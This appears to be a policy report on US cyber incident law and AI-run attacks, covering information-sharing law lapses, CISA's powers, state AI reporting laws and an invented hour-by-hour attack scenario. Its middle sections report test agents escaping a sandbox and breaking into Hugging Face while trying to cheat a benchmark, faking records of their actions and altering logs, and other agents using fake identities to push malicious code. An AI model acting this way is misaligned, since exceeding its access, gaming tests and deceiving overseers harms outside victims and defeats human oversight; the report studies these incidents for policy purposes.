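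Which account details the developer can share depends on whose account it is. An email address the attackers created for the operation is directly related to the threat, so the developer can include it. If the attackers stole an innocent customer's login, the developer should normally leave out that customer's name and report only that the login was stolen. An illegal reseller's account would take more work, since it could mix one gang's requests with those of hundreds of people who just wanted cheap access.

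Records of what the model did are often the most useful evidence, and a log of an agent's commands inside a victim's network would almost certainly qualify. The law defines a threat by its possible effect on a computer system and does not specify a human attacker, so it should also cover an AI system that broke in without instructions. However, a court might have to decide whether a program can make an "unauthorized effort", as the definition requires. Test results that only suggest a model might behave this way are less likely to qualify.

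The law also does not treat conduct as a threat if it only violates a consumer's terms of service, such as sharing a personal subscription with friends. A less obvious case is a distillation attack, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a cheaper copy. This can cost a developer a great deal of money without harming the security of any computer.

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange information. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI". He would still like Congress to update them and gave distillation attacks as an example.

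In a November 2026 report on AI and cybersecurity, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) relays experts' concern that uncertainty about liability is a major reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. GAO adds that AI-specific threats are difficult to report under the federal cyber information-sharing law because of its age. GAO's 16 policy options include long-term liability protection, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

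Daniel's reading is more convincing for AI-run attacks, because agents mostly use familiar methods against ordinary computers and the definitions already describe those methods. The experts' concern applies better to attacks on the models themselves. But even if a developer would eventually win in court, legal uncertainty can delay a warning while a company lawyer decides whether a prompt is an indicator. Congress could resolve this uncertainty by listing prompts, model outputs and agent logs as examples in the definitions.

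### Two lapses and another deadline

The law originally ran for ten years and expired at the end of September 2025. Its protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, Bureaucracy Times reports. Congress then extended the law until the end of September 2026. In September, lawmakers extended it to 11 December in a temporary funding bill, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

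The first lapse began days after Anthropic finished its investigation of the 2025 spying campaign. If Anthropic had found the spies a month later, it would have had to decide without the law's protection what to tell their victims and the government.

Companies can still share during a lapse, but they need another legal basis. The Stored Communications Act, where it applies to an AI developer, lets the developer disclose customers' messages in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. The developer in the water example could probably use this exception for the two plants with locked chemical controls. It would have a weaker case for the seven utilities that lost only customer records, though it might be able to argue that it was protecting its own rights or property.

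Daniel has seen little change in information sharing despite the lack of a long-term extension, but he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. The companies in his alliance already exchange threat data and have lawyers who know the rules. An AI company that has never sent CISA a report is more likely than they are to be discouraged.

Both parties broadly support a long-term renewal, but Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked one. He wants an amendment that would stop officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. He objects mainly to the agency CISA's work on disinformation under President Biden. The Biden administration denied that this work limited free speech and said it had ended the work anyway. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior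 Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the agency with the law, which has the same acronym.

Paul's concern about officials and social media should be debated separately, but letting the 2015 law lapse would not address it. The law's definition of a cybersecurity threat already excludes actions the First Amendment protects. Trump administration officials have asked Congress for a straightforward extension, and Peters has sponsored two bills that would extend the law until 2035. One would also have restored the protections for the period of the first lapse.

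On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups asked congressional negotiators to put a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The groups, including the Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, argued that AI systems can now find and exploit vulnerabilities "at machine speed", according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). The House included the renewal in the version it passed in July, but the Senate's version left it out.

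Congress does not appear to have renewed the law by 8 December, when *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) still described its expiry as a possibility. The Federal Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, which supports intrusion detection technology on federal agencies' networks, was due to expire the same day.

CNAS (2026), the think tank where Egan and Nie work, argues that repeated short extensions undermine the certainty companies need and that the law has not kept pace with AI. Daniel sensibly suggests addressing both problems by renewing the present law for a few years while Congress updates it. If lawmakers insisted on agreeing on new definitions first, companies could go months without any protection.

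### Where officials and companies can talk privately

The 2015 law protects particular pieces of information, but officials in a crisis also need to discuss the situation with AI developers. For example, they might want four developers to advise them on whether attackers are likely to switch from one model to another. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires many groups that advise the government to announce their meetings and open them to the public, which would make no sense during an attack.

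For almost two decades, the Department of Homeland Security avoided this problem through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a framework that let officials and industry representatives meet privately. The department ended it in March 2025, and companies became less sure what they could say when several of them met officials together. Officials can still call one company at a time, and the JCDC continues to work with its members.

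Geller reported that in September 2026 CISA was setting up a new structure, apparently called ANCHOR, for coordinating with industry. To help in an AI-driven crisis, ANCHOR would need a separate category for AI developers, because the old framework was organised around sectors such as energy and water. Otherwise, developers would be grouped under information technology with hundreds of companies that have no records of how people use AI models.

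The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Several industries already have such centres, including WaterISAC, which passed the Siemens and Cisco warnings to water utilities. An AI centre could be especially useful when a developer bans an attacker who then opens an account with a competitor. The first developer could give the centre the attacker's internet addresses and payment details, and other developers could check their own customers against them within minutes.

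Some developers can already share some of this information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. A government-backed centre would add the most if it also included smaller developers, cloud companies that host open-weight models, and the infrastructure companies that attackers are likely to target.

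### What the White House has changed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, which instructed CISA to issue binding directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. CISA issued its new patching deadlines eight days later.

The order also calls for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before their release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Early access could help officials learn what kinds of attack a model can carry out and warn defenders in time. Officials would still depend on the developer to learn who is using the model after its release.

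On 12 November, a federal AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026).

In a memo on 7 December, the White House told regulators to "immediately review" their policies and find lawful ways to encourage companies to share information voluntarily. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that agencies have 12 months for this work and that the memo covers incidents companies have no duty to disclose. Agencies are expected to propose ways to reduce the legal risk to companies that come forward, though those companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report. *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information*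 (The News International, 2026) lists power, water, health and transport among the industries concerned.

The memo could help a power company that fears a fine from its regulator. A regulator can often decide not to punish a company for something it voluntarily disclosed, and can announce that policy in advance. But a regulator cannot stop customers from suing or exempt a company from the Stored Communications Act. AI developers also have no dedicated cybersecurity regulator to make them such a promise. The memo could therefore usefully supplement the 2015 law but would not adequately replace it, and 12 months is a long wait during a wave of AI-run attacks.

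### Project Glasswing

Companies can also work together without the government. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had decided not to release the model generally because it was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. They used the model to look for flaws in their own products and in software that many others depend on.

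This approach has advantages over a government programme. A company that finds a flaw in its own product can start fixing it the same day without asking a lawyer whether it may share the details. One fix in a widely used program can protect millions of machines, including those of organisations that are unaware of CISA.

But Glasswing is designed to prevent attacks, and it does not replace a channel for reporting attacks under way. Anthropic chose the participants, and it had good reason to limit access to a model that could also help attackers. As a result, the project helped large software companies directly and small utilities only indirectly. A town water company benefits once a supplier publishes a patch and someone installs it. If attackers exploit the flaw before then, the company depends on a warning from CISA or from the developer of the model the attackers are using.

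## Responding when an AI system attacks without being told to

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, though nobody had told them to attack it. Under PPD-41, an undirected AI attack is a cyber incident like any other, but many of the government's tools are meant for finding and punishing whoever chose the target, and no person chose this one.

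### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. It ran the agents in a sandbox, a test environment that should have had no open route to the internet. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 gives these dates:

| Date | What happened |
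|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in a training run reach the internet, and around this time an OpenAI team notices some unauthorised access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advises that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes an internal service offline after agents overload it and gain control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
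| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and starts containing them |
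| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a 28 July update that the agents had also used four accounts on other companies' services.

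The victim, Hugging Face, was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion, and that the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no sign that anyone had altered the public models its users download. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the staff used an open-weight model instead. Other victims could have the same problem, and CISA and the commercial models' developers could prevent it by arranging access for responders in advance.

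OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains the break-in as an attempt by the agents to cheat on a test. It describes agents that rarely gave up on a task, even one that seemed impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, but the break-in did not improve their scores. OpenAI also found that it had rewarded similar cheating during training, which may have made the behaviour more likely.

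OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit research groups, access to records from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it investigated. There is therefore some independent evidence of what the agents did, but very little on whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped them sooner.

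### What federal agencies were told

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July. It had apparently contacted the FBI, since people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's reporting contained inaccuracies but did not identify them, according to FOX Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

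It is much less clear when OpenAI itself told the government. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, asked the FBI whether the company had disclosed the matter to federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment. FOX Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, received a briefing. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but the article gives no names or dates.

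In August, a group of House members asked OpenAI whether it had shared information with any agency and whether it had told CISA about the software flaws its models found (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). Representative Greg Casar complained in September that OpenAI's reply named no agency (Casar, 2026). There is no public confirmation that either company told CISA.

### A British test that reached a real project

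The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar accident that July. Agents powered by Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of its 122 test runs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

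The institute catalogued 19 cases in all. According to the August letter published by the Office of Representative Casar, agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions that involved real outside accounts and services and that the task did not require.

Responders need to find the operator of an AI system, who may not be its developer. The British institute that disclosed the case on 4 August was running the agent, so the model's developer was not the obvious first contact. If the maintainer had been an American company under attack, the FBI would have needed to reach the people at the institute who controlled the test.

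### Who investigates when nobody ordered the attack

The FBI leads the threat response, at least at first, because PPD-41 gives it that role whoever the attacker is. Hugging Face could not have told the FBI whether the intruder was a criminal's AI agent or a runaway test, but an FBI agent who received the company's report on 16 July had ample reason to suspect a crime.

After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", and it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Federal prosecutors can pursue a case without the victim's support. But if they decided that nobody had committed a crime, the FBI would have little reason to keep investigating why the agents attacked or whether other developers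 had the same problem, and no federal agency has that work as its main job.

Others have tried to fill the gap by requesting or opening investigations. A coalition of AI policy groups asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation (MacKenzie, in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*). Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a homeland security subcommittee, opened an inquiry in September and called OpenAI's failure to take more drastic action "reckless", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Otto (2026) reports in *OpenAI* that fifteen state attorneys general demanded details and Alabama's issued a subpoena. California's attorney general announced his own investigation. These inquiries may eventually produce a good account of the incident, but none is a response to an attack in progress.

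### Does computer crime law reach the developer?

A person who knowingly broke into Hugging Face as the agents did would have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal hacking law, and under similar state laws. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says the question becomes "more complex" when the intruder is an AI agent. No court has decided how to measure intent in such a case.

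Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) make the most developed argument for prosecution in *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr. They cite a part of the Act that covers anyone who breaks into a computer and recklessly causes damage. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI was reckless because it gave a highly capable model a hacking task, turned off safeguards and left a connection to outside networks. The risk was also known beforehand. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a commentary on the case, notes that the paper introducing ExploitGym, which OpenAI researchers co-wrote, had already documented agents looking for weaknesses other than the ones they were assigned.

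Recklessness is enough only for the damage element. The same provision first requires that someone "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization". OpenAI's staff intended to test models in a sandbox, and on the public evidence none of them intended to enter Hugging Face's computers. Even serious carelessness about containment does not clearly amount to intentional access.

Cohen and colleagues cite two cases in support. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court let a civil claim proceed over a software update that unintentionally damaged a car's system. But Morris released his program so that it would enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send the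 update, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its agents contained. The cases help a prosecutor show that a person can be responsible for what a program does after its release, but they don't establish the intent to gain access, which is missing here.

One of the agents wrote in its reasoning that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". If a human employee had written that and carried on, prosecutors would have had strong evidence of intent. However, a company's criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to Mondaq's legal analysis *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, and an AI system does not have intent in the usual legal sense. Unless a court or Congress changes that, the agent's reasoning is more useful as evidence of what happened than as evidence of anyone's guilt.

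The case would look very different if an employee had known that agents were breaking into another company and had let them continue. OpenAI staff saw unauthorised internet access in May and suspicious activity in June, but the company says nobody linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July. A prosecutor would therefore most need to establish what employees knew and when, which the outside investigators had agreed not to pursue.

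Executive Order 14409 also directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of this law against people who use AI to break into computers. A president can set prosecutors' priorities but cannot remove the law's intent requirement. Hugging Face could also sue under the Act, but it would still have to prove a violation. An ordinary negligence claim might be easier, because the company would have to show only that OpenAI had been careless and had caused harm for which the law allows compensation.

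### Victim, witness or suspect

PPD-41 lets agencies treat OpenAI as an affected entity, a witness and a possible suspect at the same time, but it gives them no procedure for doing so. OpenAI was an "affected entity" under the directive because its agents had seized control of part of its own network. It was also the best witness, because it held the records of what the agents had done. The FBI also had reason to ask whether anyone at the company had committed a crime.

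That could slow the response. CISA wants the developer to share everything quickly so that it can warn other victims, but the developer's lawyers may advise saying as little as possible until they know what prosecutors intend. The 2015 information-sharing law would not resolve the lawyers' concern, because it does not shield a company from prosecution for the attack itself.

PPD-41 also directs federal responders to generally defer to affected entities about notifying other affected companies and the public. This makes sense for an ordinary victim, but much less for a developer whose system is doing the attacking, because the developer has strong reasons to delay bad news and some victims may not know about the attack. Agencies can depart from this rule, and they should do so whenever a developer's own system may have entered someone else's network.

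The agencies do not appear to have formed a coordination group for this incident. It probably fell below the severity threshold, because the harm was largely confined to two companies that could handle it. The case for a group would have been strong if the agents had altered popular models that thousands of organisations download. Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) reports that former officials and security experts see little reason to think federal networks are safe from such an accident, and points to old equipment, contractors and agencies' own use of AI.

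### Who has to report

No general federal law required either company to report to CISA, and CIRCIA's reporting duties were not yet in force. If they had been, Hugging Face would probably have had to report, if the rule covered it. OpenAI might have had to as well, because the agents took over a cluster at OpenAI. It could have argued that this was a test it had authorised, since CIRCIA excludes good-faith testing done at the owner's request. I doubt that argument would succeed for systems the agents had no permission to enter, but CISA has not ruled on it.

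California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

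The threshold is high. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

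A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

Jonathan Snow, a senior official at the emergency services office, told state legislators that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold". He is clearly right about the first three kinds, since nobody was hurt. The fourth is a closer call, because investigators found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter logs. The law excludes evaluations designed to bring out this deceptive behaviour. KQED reads it as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. A state lawyer could at least have argued that the exclusion did not apply, but would still have had to show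 an increased risk of catastrophe.

Even a report to California might not have reached federal responders. Under the text of the law on Counsel Stack, state officials may pass reports to the federal government, but the section does not require officials to forward anything to CISA. The same text exempts the reports from public records requests. OpenAI opposed an earlier, stricter California bill but now wants SB 53 strengthened, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

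New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets a shorter deadline. When the governor signed it in December 2025, her office announced that large developers would have to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it would not cover the incidents of 2026.

The best argument for a wider reporting duty is what happened after OpenAI's announcement, which prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. According to Cohen and colleagues, the review found that Claude models had entered the production systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. A duty to report any unauthorised entry into an outsider's system, whether or not it caused injuries, would have covered all of these cases. It would also be narrow enough not to overwhelm officials with reports of agents that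 only misbehaved inside a sandbox.

### The October guidance on test environments

By 16 October 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence had issued voluntary joint guidance on test environments. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the government's most detailed advice on securing these environments.

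The agencies ask developers to put stronger technical limits on what agents in a test can reach and to use separate monitoring tools to check those limits. Testers should search their systems for anything agents have left behind to regain access or communicate with each other. They should not rely on AI alone to supervise AI. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that doing so had become almost universal because there is so much data to read. The guidance also encourages developers to let independent auditors assess their controls.

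Two other recommendations matter more during an incident. Developers should write "shut down policies" that define when to take a model or test offline, and senior executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart, after hearing the risks. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff decided that a suspicious run could continue. A written policy might have required them to stop it. If the restart on 7 July had needed an executive's approval, that executive might have asked what the agents had been doing since May.

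OpenAI has since promised something similar. Otto reports that OpenAI's monitoring will alert staff within 30 minutes and automatically pause work if nobody resolves the problem. That is faster than any government procedure. But the agencies have no power to check that OpenAI or its competitors keep such promises, and the guidance depends on a developer's willingness to lose time on a valuable project.

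### Can anyone order a model paused?

The federal cyber incident authorities don't let anyone order OpenAI to stop a test. CISA could only tell federal civilian agencies to disconnect an OpenAI product. The FBI could ask a judge for a warrant to search or seize the machines behind an attack, but it would need probable cause to believe there is evidence of a crime. That is easy to show while the intruder is unknown and harder once the developer has explained that nobody meant to attack. A victim that knew whom to sue could ask a court for an injunction.

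According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. However, export controls are a trade power, not a cyber incident authority.

Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, warned in August that prescriptive regulation could be obsolete within 48 hours and said he preferred a flexible structure for sharing information, according to CIO Dive. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to maintain a kill switch. OpenAI already had the means to stop its test, but it didn't know that its agents were attacking someone, and earlier it had failed to judge that a suspicious run had to stop.

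There are good reasons to leave the decision to developers. They know which machines an agent is using and what will break if they turn it off. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used to communicate. An official with a legal order would have had to ask those responders to do the same work.

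But OpenAI was quick only once it understood the problem. Its claim to be the fastest responder is true of the shutdown but of almost none of the steps that had to come before it. Twelve days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the start of containment, and the last related version ran until 29 July. The companies were in touch on 17 July but did not realise they were dealing with the same agents.

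A government order would not have protected Hugging Face either. The intrusion was over by 13 July, and officials did not yet know whose agents were responsible. A pause would clearly have helped only in late June, and no outsider knew about that alert. The power to order a pause is therefore of little use without a duty to report. On the day Hugging Face reported the intrusion, the FBI could have asked every large developer to check its own test runs. That would have been more useful than an order and would have required no new law.

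I still think Congress should authorize officials to order a developer to stop an AI system that is attacking outsiders, because a developer that knows about the attack may hesitate if stopping would be expensive or embarrassing. Officials should have to show specific evidence that the system has entered someone else's network. The order should cover only the runs involved, last perhaps 72 hours unless a judge extends it, and require the operator to preserve its records.

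The bar for issuing an order can be fairly low for an internal test, where a mistaken order sets research back a few days. It should be much higher for a model in public use, since hospitals and security teams may depend on it and a careless order could do more damage than the agent. The order should also go to whoever is running the system. In the British case, that was a foreign government institute. An American order would not have bound it, so officials would have had to call and ask for its cooperation.

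## A hypothetical attack followed hour by hour

In this invented scenario, AI agents break into 40 utilities, 12 hospitals and 3 federal civilian agencies through a newly disclosed software flaw over the Fourth of July weekend in 2027. A criminal gang chose the targets, so this is an AI-run attack and not an accident like the one at Hugging Face.

This section follows two versions of the attack. In the first, the gang uses a model hosted by an American developer, who can see and suspend the gang's accounts. In the second, the gang runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

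### Assumptions

- Hour 0 is 6 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 2 July 2027. Independence Day falls on a Sunday, so most offices stay closed until Tuesday morning.
- At hour 0, a company discloses a flaw in its remote-access software and releases a patch. Outsiders can reach the flaw over the internet, automate attacks on it and take full control of the machine.
- Federal agencies' three days to install the patch start at hour 0 and do not pause for the holiday.
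- The agents enter the first victim at hour 6 and the last at hour 14. They copy enough files at each utility and hospital to make the theft reportable.
- From hour 15, the agents also lock the computers of one utility or hospital every hour. At the federal agencies they only copy files.
- The 40 utilities are 30 water utilities, 21 of them owned by local governments, and 10 private power companies. The hospitals are private.
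- CISA's final reporting rule matches its 2024 proposal, is in force and covers all 52 utilities and hospitals. The 2015 information-sharing law is also in force, and PPD-41 is unchanged.
- Phones and the internet keep working, and officials answer at any hour.

The last assumption is optimistic. CSIS describes a hypothetical 2030 attack that takes down phone lines as well as power and banking. In such an attack, few of the calls below would get through.

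### First version: a hosted model

| Time | Who knows what | Authority, and whether it orders or asks | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0, Fri 18:00 | Anyone who reads the company's notice knows about the flaw | CISA's standing directive orders federal civilian agencies to patch; CISA can only advise everyone else | Hour 72, Mon 18:00 |
| Hour 6, Sat 00:00 | Only the gang knows that the break-ins have begun | None | None |
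| Hour 16, Sat 10:00 | A hospital finds that an intruder has locked its patient records, and calls the FBI | The reporting rule orders the hospital to tell CISA; the FBI asks it for evidence | Hour 88, Tue 10:00 |
| Hour 18, Sat 12:00 | The developer has noticed three suspicious accounts and suspends them | None; the developer acts by its own choice | None |
| Hour 19, Sat 13:00 | CISA and the FBI have the developer's list of 55 victims | CISA asks utilities and hospitals to disconnect the software, and offers help | None |
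| Hour 23, Sat 17:00 | The three federal agencies have confirmed the break-ins | An emergency directive orders all federal civilian agencies to disconnect the software | Hour 35, Sun 05:00 |
| Hour 40, Sun 10:00 | A coordination group compares the agencies' evidence | PPD-41 directs federal agencies to work together; the group can only ask companies to help | None |
| Hour 42, Sun 12:00 | CISA reaches the last victim, a town water utility | The reporting rule orders the utility to report | Hour 114, Wed 12:00 |
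| Hour 69, Mon 15:00 | A power company pays a ransom | The reporting rule orders the company to report the payment | Hour 93, Tue 15:00 |
| Hour 160, Fri 10:00 | CISA knows that the first hospital has missed its deadline and ignored a follow-up request | CISA can order the hospital to answer by subpoena | The date in the subpoena |

The developer suspends the accounts only three hours after the agents start locking computers, but too late to prevent any of the break-ins. By then the agents have locked computers at the hospital, a water utility and a power company. The other 49 utilities and hospitals have lost files but can keep working.

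Much depends on the developer's staff making this decision on a holiday Saturday, even though a wrong guess would cut off a paying customer. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call team decided to let a suspicious test run continue.

With the list of victims, CISA can start calling them on Saturday afternoon. If each of the 52 calls took half an hour, including the time to find a number, four people could finish in six and a half hours. The timetable allows 23 hours because some utilities will have nobody in the office.

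CISA still needs the emergency directive after the developer stops the agents, because the gang has whatever passwords its agents copied and other attackers can use the same flaw. By Thursday, one of the three agencies confirms that the agents copied 140,000 people's records. Under the budget office's usual criteria, that automatically makes the incident significant, but the coordination group has already been working for four days.

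If the gang had an open-weight model ready, its agents might be locking computers again by Saturday evening. The list would then be more useful than the suspension, because CISA could use it to warn the 49 organisations whose computers the agents had not yet locked.

### Second version: an open-weight model

Nothing changes until noon on Saturday, hour 16, when the first hospital calls the FBI. The FBI asks the large American AI developers to search their records for matching activity, and by Saturday night none has found any. This suggests that the gang is running its own model, but it doesn't help officials identify victims.

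At hour 26 (8 p.m. on Saturday), a federal agency notices an intruder and tells CISA. CISA issues its emergency directive at midnight, adds the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and publishes an alert. Federal agencies have until noon on Sunday to disconnect the software. Most of the small utilities have nobody at work to read the alert.

The agents keep locking one organisation an hour until 8 a.m. on Sunday, when the total reaches 19 utilities and 5 hospitals. In this scenario, the gang then stops and waits for ransom payments.

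On Sunday afternoon, an FBI analyst links 11 reports. The coordination group first meets on Monday morning, at hour 64. It knows about the victims that have called and others that sector agencies have found by calling around.

The remaining 28 utilities and hospitals have lost only files, and their systems work normally. Their staff return to work at 8 a.m. on Tuesday, read CISA's alert and start checking. An organisation that finds the break-in immediately has until 8 a.m. on Friday to report it. If 16 of the 28 find it by the end of the week, CISA will know about 43 of the 55 victims on day 7. The other 12 have broken no reporting rule, because nobody there yet believes anything happened.

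| Step | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Agents stop | Hour 18, when the developer suspends the accounts | After hour 38, when the gang chooses |
| Utilities and hospitals locked | 3 | 24 |
| Officials know all 55 victims | Hour 19 | Not by day 7 |
| CISA issues its emergency directive | Hour 23 | Hour 30 |
| Federal agencies must disconnect | Hour 35 | Hour 42 |
| Coordination group meets | Hour 40 | Hour 64 |
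| Last report due during the week | Hour 114 | Hour 158 |
| Federal agencies must patch | Hour 72 | Hour 72 |

Officials have the same legal powers in both versions. CISA can order only the three federal agencies to protect their systems. It can subpoena a hospital that stays silent, but not any of the 21 water utilities that local governments own. In the version with an open-weight model, officials use these powers later and know about fewer victims.

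The Secretary of Homeland Security has a better case for declaring a significant incident in the second version, because 24 organisations need repairs at once. A declaration at noon on Tuesday would have to appear in the Federal Register by noon on Friday. If the $100 million response fund were still full and divided equally among those organisations, each would get a little over $4 million.

### Could the agencies keep to this timetable?

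CISA could probably issue the emergency directive on time. It issued the SolarWinds directive on a Sunday, and the Cisco directive during a shutdown.

Federal agencies would find it harder to disconnect the software within 12 hours on a holiday weekend. In the Cisco case, they had more than a day just to list their equipment. Some would surely miss the deadline, and CISA could not penalise them.

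The coordination group is the most likely to be late. The SolarWinds group formed three days after CISA's directive. At that pace, the group in the first version would not meet until 5 p.m. on Tuesday, after the agents had been idle for three days.

CISA would also have trouble sending people to victims. In the second version, sending a team of four to each locked organisation would require 96 responders at once.

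### CISA's staff

Nearly 1,000 CISA employees, almost a third of the workforce, quit or lost their jobs between the start of Trump's second term and August 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). House Democrats asked GAO to examine how the losses had affected CISA's ability to respond to threats.

A November 2025 memo obtained by Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, put CISA's vacancy rate at about 40% in key mission areas. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said in June 2026 that CISA was "about half-staffed from what we need to be", according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026). Mullin was comparing CISA with the size he thinks it should be, so his figure does not contradict the smaller losses that Greig reports.

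The cuts fell heavily on regional cybersecurity advisers, who are CISA's main contacts with local utilities and hospitals. In the hypothetical, an adviser might have the plant manager's mobile number, while someone in Washington would have to look for it on a Saturday.

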